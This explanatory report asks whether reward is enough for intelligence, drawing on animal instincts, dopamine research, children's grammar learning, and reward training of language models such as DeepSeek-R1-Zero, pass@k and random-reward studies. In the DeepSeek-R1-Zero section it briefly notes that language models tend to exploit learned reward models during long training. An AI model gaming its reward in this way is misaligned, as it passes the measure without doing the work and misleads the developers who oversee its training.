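Some abilities appear without reward or much experience. Oldfield mice dig long burrows with an escape tunnel, while closely related deer mice dig short burrows with no escape tunnel. In 2013, Jesse Weber, Hopi Hoekstra and colleagues reported that laboratory-raised mice still dug the burrows typical of their species. By crossing the two species, they linked the differences to a few regions of the genome.

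Silver and colleagues accept that agents need some innate knowledge but expect it to matter less over long lives in rich environments. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave it a larger role in his 2019 essay *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*. He argued that most animal behaviour comes from brain wiring present at birth or soon after, and that genes must encode this wiring in a highly compressed form.

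His argument starts from the size of the human genome. It has about 3 billion letters, each of which can be one of four, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons. If each connects to 1,000 others, there are $10^{14}$ connections, and naming the target of each one takes about 37 bits:

$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

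A complete list of connections would therefore need about 600,000 times as much space as the genome has. The genome must instead contain rules for building the brain, such as which types of cell should connect.

These numbers limit how complicated the innate wiring can be, but not how many connections it covers or how useful it is. A short rule can specify many connections, just as a one-line program can print a million digits. So the numbers don't by themselves show that most of the wiring is learned from experience.

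Later experiments tested whether such compression could preserve an ability. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues used a small network as an artificial genome. It received labels for two neurons in a larger network and produced the strength of the connection between them. The small network had far fewer adjustable numbers than the large one. Yet before any training of their own, large networks built from its output could recognise images almost as well as fully trained ones. On harder problems, the compressed wiring also helped them learn new tasks.

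The researchers first had to optimise the artificial genome on labelled images. Their results show that a small code can carry a useful ability, but not that real genes carry abilities in this form. The results are also compatible with Silver and colleagues' view that innate knowledge must have a source.

### Whether evolution counts as reward maximisation

Someone who thinks reward is enough can argue that the oldfield mouse's ability to dig its burrow came from evolution, which maximised reproductive success. On that view, the burrow is a product of reward, even though the mouse was never rewarded for learning to dig it.

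The reply replaces the individual learner with a population, and the individual's rewards with reproductive success. A reinforcement learner changes its own behaviour in response to rewards it receives during its life. A mouse receives no reward signal for having grandchildren, and natural selection changes later populations rather than the mouse. The reply therefore supports a claim about where the individual's prior came from, but it can't support the claim that an individual could acquire the same abilities from its own rewards.

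That claim still predicts that innate abilities helped an animal's ancestors reproduce, and that animals tend to lose abilities that use up resources but no longer help, as many cave fish have lost their sight. Biologists can check these predictions, and some traits will not fit them. Hamidi and Deacon point out that populations also change through chance and during periods of weak selection, and that an organism needs only to be good enough to survive. Evolution can produce an ability that helps animals reproduce without ever reaching the best possible one.

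Evolution also supplied the animal's rewards. Hamidi and Deacon discuss theories in which reward comes from keeping quantities such as body temperature within safe limits, and note that these theories still rely on evolution to explain the limits. A hungry rat doesn't have to learn that relief from hunger is good, because its reward function is innate. It is therefore misleading to credit what the rat learns from food to reward alone, when its genes also contributed.

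### Dopamine and prediction errors

The best evidence that brains learn from reward comes from dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys with the prediction error that reinforcement learners use to correct their value estimates. This error is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse.

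When a monkey received an unexpected drop of juice, its dopamine neurons fired in a burst. After the monkey learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal rather than the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dipped at the time it was due.

A reinforcement learner's error follows the same pattern. If the juice has a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, unexpected juice gives an error of 1, because the monkey had expected nothing. Once the monkey fully expects the juice, the error is 0. If the expected juice doesn't come, the error is −1. The signal now gives an error of 1, because it arrives without warning and raises the expected reward from 0 to 1.

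These recordings alone don't show that dopamine causes learning. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether it does in rats. A rat that already expects sugar after one signal normally learns little about a second signal added alongside the first, because the sugar is no surprise. When the researchers artificially activated dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second signal.

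Dopamine can also guide learning when nobody provides a reward. A young zebra finch practises alone and gradually improves its song. In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (2025), Jonathan Kasdin and colleagues reported that dopamine in a singing-related part of the brain rose when an attempt was closer to the bird's eventual adult song than its recent attempts had been, and fell when it was further away. This is good evidence for a kind of intrinsic reward, which the researchers could measure separately from the learning it was meant to explain. But the finch must already have some standard for judging its song, which it normally gets by listening to an adult.

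Other dopamine signals seem to carry no information about reward. Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues studied mice that heard a sound and had to choose left or right to get water. They described the results in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025). In one region, the tail of the striatum, dopamine reflected how unexpected the mouse's movement was:

$$\text{action error} = 1 - P(\text{the action taken} \mid \text{the sound})$$

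If a mouse goes left after a certain sound 30% of the time, going left gives an error of 0.7. The error strengthens the link between that sound and going left, so the next error is smaller. This happens whether or not going left was the right choice, so the researchers call the error *value-free*. The error signal helps turn repeated choices into habits.

This signal can't teach the task alone, because it would strengthen wrong choices as readily as right ones. Greenstreet and colleagues found that it supports reward-guided learning only alongside the ordinary reward error, which first makes the right choices more common. Their results therefore don't overturn the older account of dopamine, but they count against the idea that one reward signal trains the whole brain.

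Reward signals in the brain may not form a single number. Hamidi and Deacon cite work from 2024 in which individual dopamine neurons signaled prediction errors about different features of the situation. This could still be compatible with one overall objective, because many parts of a learner can share the job of predicting a single reward.

### Approval and children's grammar

Children's learning of their first language is hard to explain by reward because they learn it so reliably with so little explicit teaching. If approval taught grammar, parents would have to approve of correct sentences more often than incorrect ones. In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon checked whether parents did this, using recordings of three young children talking with their parents.

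They found that parents' approval depended mostly on whether a child's sentence was true. When a girl called her mother "he a girl", the mother agreed, because she was female. When another child said in a grammatical sentence that a television programme was on Tuesday, the parent disagreed, because it was on a different day. A child who learned only from this approval might learn to say true things, but would have little reason to say them grammatically.

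Brown and Hanlon also found that parents responded appropriately about as often to ungrammatical sentences as to grammatical ones. This weakens a reply that a reward theorist could make, that children are rewarded by being understood, as when a child gets juice sooner by asking clearly. Being understood can still give children a reason to talk, and may help them learn which words work, but it gives them much less reason to replace "he a girl" with "she's a girl", since the first already works.

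Parents do give some less direct feedback. Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues found in 1984 that mothers of two-year-olds repeated about 20% of their children's ungrammatical sentences, often with corrections, and about 12% of the grammatical ones. A repetition is therefore a very unreliable hint that something was wrong. Gary Marcus calculated in 1993 that a child relying on such hints would have to repeat the same sentence at least 85 times to rule it out.

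Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark made a better case for feedback in 2003, when they found that parents often restated young children's mistakes in the correct form and that the children sometimes took up the correction. If a child says "he falled" and a parent replies "yes, he fell", the child immediately hears the right word. This example gives the child far more information than approval or disapproval could.

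## Experiments with pretrained language models

A language model's training begins with *pretraining*, in which a network learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Developers can then train the resulting *base model* with verifiable rewards. This further training has greatly improved models' scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether a model learns anything new from the rewards or mainly learns to use what it already knew from pretraining.

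### Comparing answers within a group

The most common training method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek explains it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$. The training software then calculates each answer's *advantage*, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average:

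$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes 16 answers and four are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one.

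Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To keep single updates small, the method limits, or *clips*, the credit for changing a token's probability. If $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, its contribution is

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, making a token in a good answer more than 1.2 times as likely earns no further credit in that update.

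PPO, the older method that GRPO simplifies, trains a second network to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out. DeepSeek's researchers consider this estimate unreliable for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. GRPO avoids the problem by comparing only finished answers.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as a critical weakness of this kind of training, especially in subjects that are new to the model. A model that solves a question in 1% of attempts has an 85% chance of getting all 16 answers wrong.

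### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Developers usually train a base model on worked examples before rewarding it. DeepSeek skipped that step when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because its researchers suspected that human examples would limit what the model explored. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model, and gave it a short instruction to write its reasoning before its answer.

The reward had two equally weighted parts. The first was for accuracy, which a program checked by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the model's code on tests. The second was for separating the reasoning from the answer in the required format. Neither part measured the quality of the reasoning. The researchers avoided learned reward models for these questions because they had found that language models tend to exploit them during long training. They also left out mathematical proofs,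 which are hard to check automatically.

Their main measure was the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. On the 2024 problems, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, well above the average human competitor. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists an earlier figure of 71.0%. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

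The model's answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. In one answer, the model stopped partway through some algebra, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back over the problem from the beginning. The researchers call this an "aha moment". Nobody had rewarded the model for checking its work, so the habit presumably spread because answers that included it were correct more often. Silver and colleagues predict this kind of result, in which a simple reward produces an ability that no one has specified.

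The word "wait" was almost absent early in training and became much more common after step 8,000. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The higher limit may therefore explain part of the change.

Some of the test problems may also have appeared in the pretraining text. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with test questions, but it acknowledges that its filter could not catch paraphrases and that benchmarks from before 2024 may be affected. The pretraining data ended in July 2024, so a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after that date is a better test. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant built from the same base model, scored 43.2%.

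DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and several further stages of training. DeepSeek-R1 is therefore weaker evidence about what a model can learn from reward without worked examples.

### What pretraining supplies

DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 512 answers at each step, or about 5.3 million in total. Checking an answer for accuracy produced at most one bit of information, so all the checks together produced at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes. The limit for AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million game results is similar. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 59 terabytes of text at roughly four bytes a token. Much of this text is repetitive, and the network can't store it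 all, but pretraining still provided far more information than the rewards did.

Pretraining acts as a prior because it determines which answers the model is likely to try. A network with random weights that chose each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{50}$ attempts, so its first reward would be even harder to find than the one at the combination lock. A base model, by contrast, already writes sentences, algebra and working programs. DeepSeek's researchers similarly say that the mathematics and code in the pretraining text let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning can pick out the good ones.

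They also noticed that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some of its reasoning habits from other AI systems. To test whether reward training needs such text, they applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 updates, the model solved 22.3% of the AIME problems from 2024 and 18.1% of those from 2025. The version that its developers had trained to follow instructions solved 7.9% and 4.6%. This is good evidence that reward can improve a model that has not seen another model's long reasoning, although its pretraining had focused on mathematics.

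The next table compares models trained on rewards directly after pretraining. The figures in the second and fourth rows come from *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, and the others from *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Model after reward training | Base model | Parameters | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 671 billion | 77.9% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | 7 billion | 56.4% |
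| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 32 billion | 47.0% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7 billion | 43.3% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero | Qwen2-Math-7B | 7 billion | 22.3% |

DeepSeek's first attempts, with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful gains on the AIME. As the answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. The researchers concluded that the method needs a large base model. Size seems to be only part of the explanation, because one 7-billion-parameter model in the table did better than another with 32 billion. The content of the pretraining text probably matters too, though these teams also used different questions and training settings.

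The strongest language models of 2026 are pretrained too, so even high scores can't show whether reward would be enough without a prior. Developers also give open models very large priors. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the open model Kimi K2 learned from 15.5 trillion tokens before its later training, and the much smaller Nemotron 3 Nano learned from 25 trillion.

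### Whether training adds new abilities

If a trained model solves a problem that its base model usually fails, it may have learned something new, or it may have become more likely to give an answer that the base model already gave occasionally. To tell these apart, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, let both models try each problem many times. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the formula for its expected value, where $p_i$ is the chance that a single answer to problem $i$ is correct and $N$ is the number of problems:

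$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - (1-p_i)^k\right]$$

For example, suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of its attempts and the second in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts but never the second.

| Answers per problem ($k$) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 50% |
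| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants a single answer, but the base model can solve more of the test problems if it has enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, and in models of several sizes. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 steadily fell. On the AIME, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve.

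Changing the training method made little difference. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms by subtracting each trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. On new problems of the same kind, all six gaps were between 42.6 and 43.9 points. So even if training only makes existing abilities more reliable, these algorithms fell far short of making them fully reliable. Generating 32 answers per question during training instead of eight helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large $k$.

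They also checked whether the trained model's reasoning was unusual by the base model's standards. They measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns high probabilities to the tokens in a text. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's own lower-perplexity solutions. This evidence is weaker than the pass@k results because it came from two problems and because perplexity averages over all the tokens, so it can hide an important but unlikely step. If the base model gave one step in a 1,000-token solution only a one-in-a-million chance, that step would raise the perplexity by just 1.4%.

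*Distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate the written solutions of a stronger one, gave a different result. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model as $k$ increased. DeepSeek found a similar advantage in ordinary accuracy. Its distilled 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 47.0% for the reward-trained model of that size in the table. So a model of this size can learn to reason better than it did from reward training alone.

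Distillation doesn't remove the need for reward, because the teacher must first acquire its skill, and DeepSeek-R1 acquired much of its skill from rewards. Nvidia's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) found that imitating a strong teacher is very effective for smaller models, but says that going beyond the teacher requires large-scale training on verifiable rewards.

### Doubts about pass@k

A model can reach a correct answer by luck, and more attempts make this more likely. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes the general objection that pass@k approaches 100% as $k$ grows for any model with a nonzero chance of giving the correct answer, so catching up at large $k$ need not reflect an ability to reason.

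One remedy is to count an answer only if the reasoning is correct too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) does this with a measure called CoT-Pass@K, in which another language model checks each solution several times. The researchers also read many of the base model's solutions and found that it often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. Reward training looks better by this measure than by pass@k, but the result depends on how well the judging model detects mistakes.

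Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and checked some solutions by hand. In GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, there were 25 problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one of its solutions had sound reasoning. On the harder AIME, the same was true for five of the six problems that they could judge clearly. These samples are small, but the results for programming support the finding, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing therefore explains some of the base models' success at large $k$, but probably not all of it.

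*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping $k$ between 2 and 32, which limits the effect of luck. This would also hide some real but rare abilities. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 28% chance of solving it within 32 attempts.

Another difficulty is that a large gain in reliability can amount to a new ability. As with the combination lock, a base model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time solves the whole problem only about once in a million attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it solves the long problem 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but it could not in practice produce the complete solution. On this view, the dispute is partly about whether a new combination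 of old steps counts as a new ability.

### Problems the base model never solves

The most direct reply to Yue and colleagues would be a trained model that solves problems its base model fails in every attempt. In 2025, researchers at Nvidia claimed to have achieved this with ProRL, which trains a model for much longer than usual on a wider mix of tasks. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tests the claim with families of artificial programming problems, some of which the starting model never solved in a large number of attempts. Rewards stayed close to zero for a long time during training, and then the models' accuracy rose abruptly to nearly perfect.

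Such a result is strong evidence that reward training can make a model succeed at tasks where sampling from the starting model has practically no chance of success, but it does not show that the chance was exactly zero. If a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, 1,000 samples will probably contain no success, but a training run with five million samples would contain about 50. If every answer had failed completely, training would have had nothing to reinforce, so the first useful signal must have come from rare successes or some additional help.

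*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that, in ordinary reward training, the problems that most require new reasoning are also those where no sampled answer earns a reward. The learner therefore needs outside structure before reward can help. The proposed remedy is a *curriculum*, which presents problems in a planned order. In the example with 20 steps, a designer could begin with versions that need only four. The base model would solve these once in 16 attempts on average, often enough for training to begin. The designer would supply knowledge about how to break up the task, much as Salimans and Chen did when they started their game-playing agent near the reward.

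*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also reports that ordinary training can make a model lose abilities, mostly on problems that the base model rarely solves. Correct answers to these problems seldom appear in the small groups of answers used for training, so the reward does little to preserve them as training on other problems changes the model. The researchers kept the model close to its base version on these problems and trained it normally on those the base model had solved often enough. In a study with 3,000 prompts, this preserved rare solutions that standard GRPO lost.

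This suggests that the training method partly caused the loss Yue and colleagues found, and that designers may be able to correct it. However, the experiment shows only that training can preserve rare solutions, which is easier than discovering new ones.

### Random and incorrect rewards

If a model gains most of its ability in pretraining, even a reward that carries no information might improve its performance. Shao and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so only 7.7 points of that gain depended on the rewards being correct. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), the Qwen models also improved when the reward depended only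 on an answer's format, and even when it favoured wrong answers.

Two other model families, Llama and OLMo2, gained little or became worse, and most of Qwen's gains disappeared on the 2025 AIME problems. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

If a coin toss decides each reward, the updates that raise and lower any token's probability should cancel out on average. Clipping can upset this balance. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the upper limit for a token with a probability of 0.01 is 0.012, but a token at 0.9 has no effective limit, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. A common token in a rewarded answer can therefore gain more probability than a rare one, and training may strengthen habits that the model already has. Shao and colleagues think this happened with Qwen2.5-Math, which often reasons by writing computer code and does well with that method.

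*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found instead that, under random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers. A narrower spread can make a strong model more consistent, but it can also fix a model on a poor solution, so the paper doesn't treat it as a substitute for a real reward. *Checking the Checkers* cites other work finding that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful signal, and that models outside the Qwen family can also gain from random rewards if they are strong enough.

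Qwen2.5-Math may have seen the MATH-500 test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that meaningless rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers, which would explain how they could raise its test score.

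*Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that its training data does not appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. This answers only part of the objection, because a model that has memorised the test can improve on it whatever data it trains on afterwards.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trains models from the OLMo-2 family with random rewards. Two versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, but one changed more than the other, so the difference must have come from the starting models. In another test, the prompts were random tokens, and the effect of training depended on whether they came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The researchers suggest that the prompt brings out useful behaviour and that some of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

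Memorisation is the best-supported explanation for the large gains on MATH-500, because it also explains why they disappear on newer problems. It does not explain every case, and *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules. These results are a reason to test what a model learns from reward on problems written after pretraining, with a random reward as a control, because almost any reward could raise the score on an old benchmark.

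### Giving a model better habits before the reward

The experiments with random rewards changed the reward while keeping the starting model fixed. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) instead used the same reward to train two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained the models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, the player can reach 32 by computing $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$.

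Both models began with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen was right about 60% of the time and Llama about 30%.

To explain why reward training improved Qwen more than Llama, Gandhi and colleagues examined four reasoning habits: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen used all four more often than Llama before any reward training. Reward can strengthen a habit only if the habit sometimes appears in a successful answer, so they suspected that Llama used these habits too rarely for reward to strengthen them.

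To test this, they first trained Llama on a small number of Countdown solutions that showed these habits, written by another language model, Claude. When they repeated the reward training, Llama did as well as Qwen. The reward strengthened checking and backtracking. When the examples had included all four habits, intermediate goals and working backwards became less common during the reward training.

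Two controls help show what the examples contributed. In one, the examples had the usual length but contained placeholder text instead of reasoning, and Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%. In the other, the example solutions all reached wrong answers but showed the right habits, and Llama did as well as it had with correct examples. Evidently, Llama had learned a way of searching for solutions that training with the reward could build on, and it did not need correct answers to learn it.

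The researchers also changed the text that Llama learned from before training it with rewards. They selected mathematical web pages that showed the four habits, and another model rewrote them as questions, reasoning and answers. Llama continued its pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this material, far fewer than the trillions used to build a base model. When it was then trained with rewards, it matched Qwen's improvement on Countdown. A control version, trained on the same amount of rewritten text but with few examples of the habits, improved only a little.

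These experiments are the clearest evidence in this report that the prior can determine whether a given reward works, because the game, the reward and the original network stayed the same. They cover only two small models and one game, in which checking and backtracking are unusually useful, so other tasks may depend on other habits. A designer also may not always have to supply the habits in advance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero almost never used the word "wait" in its early answers but came to use it often without any examples, though with a base model about 200 times as large and more than 40 times as many training steps.
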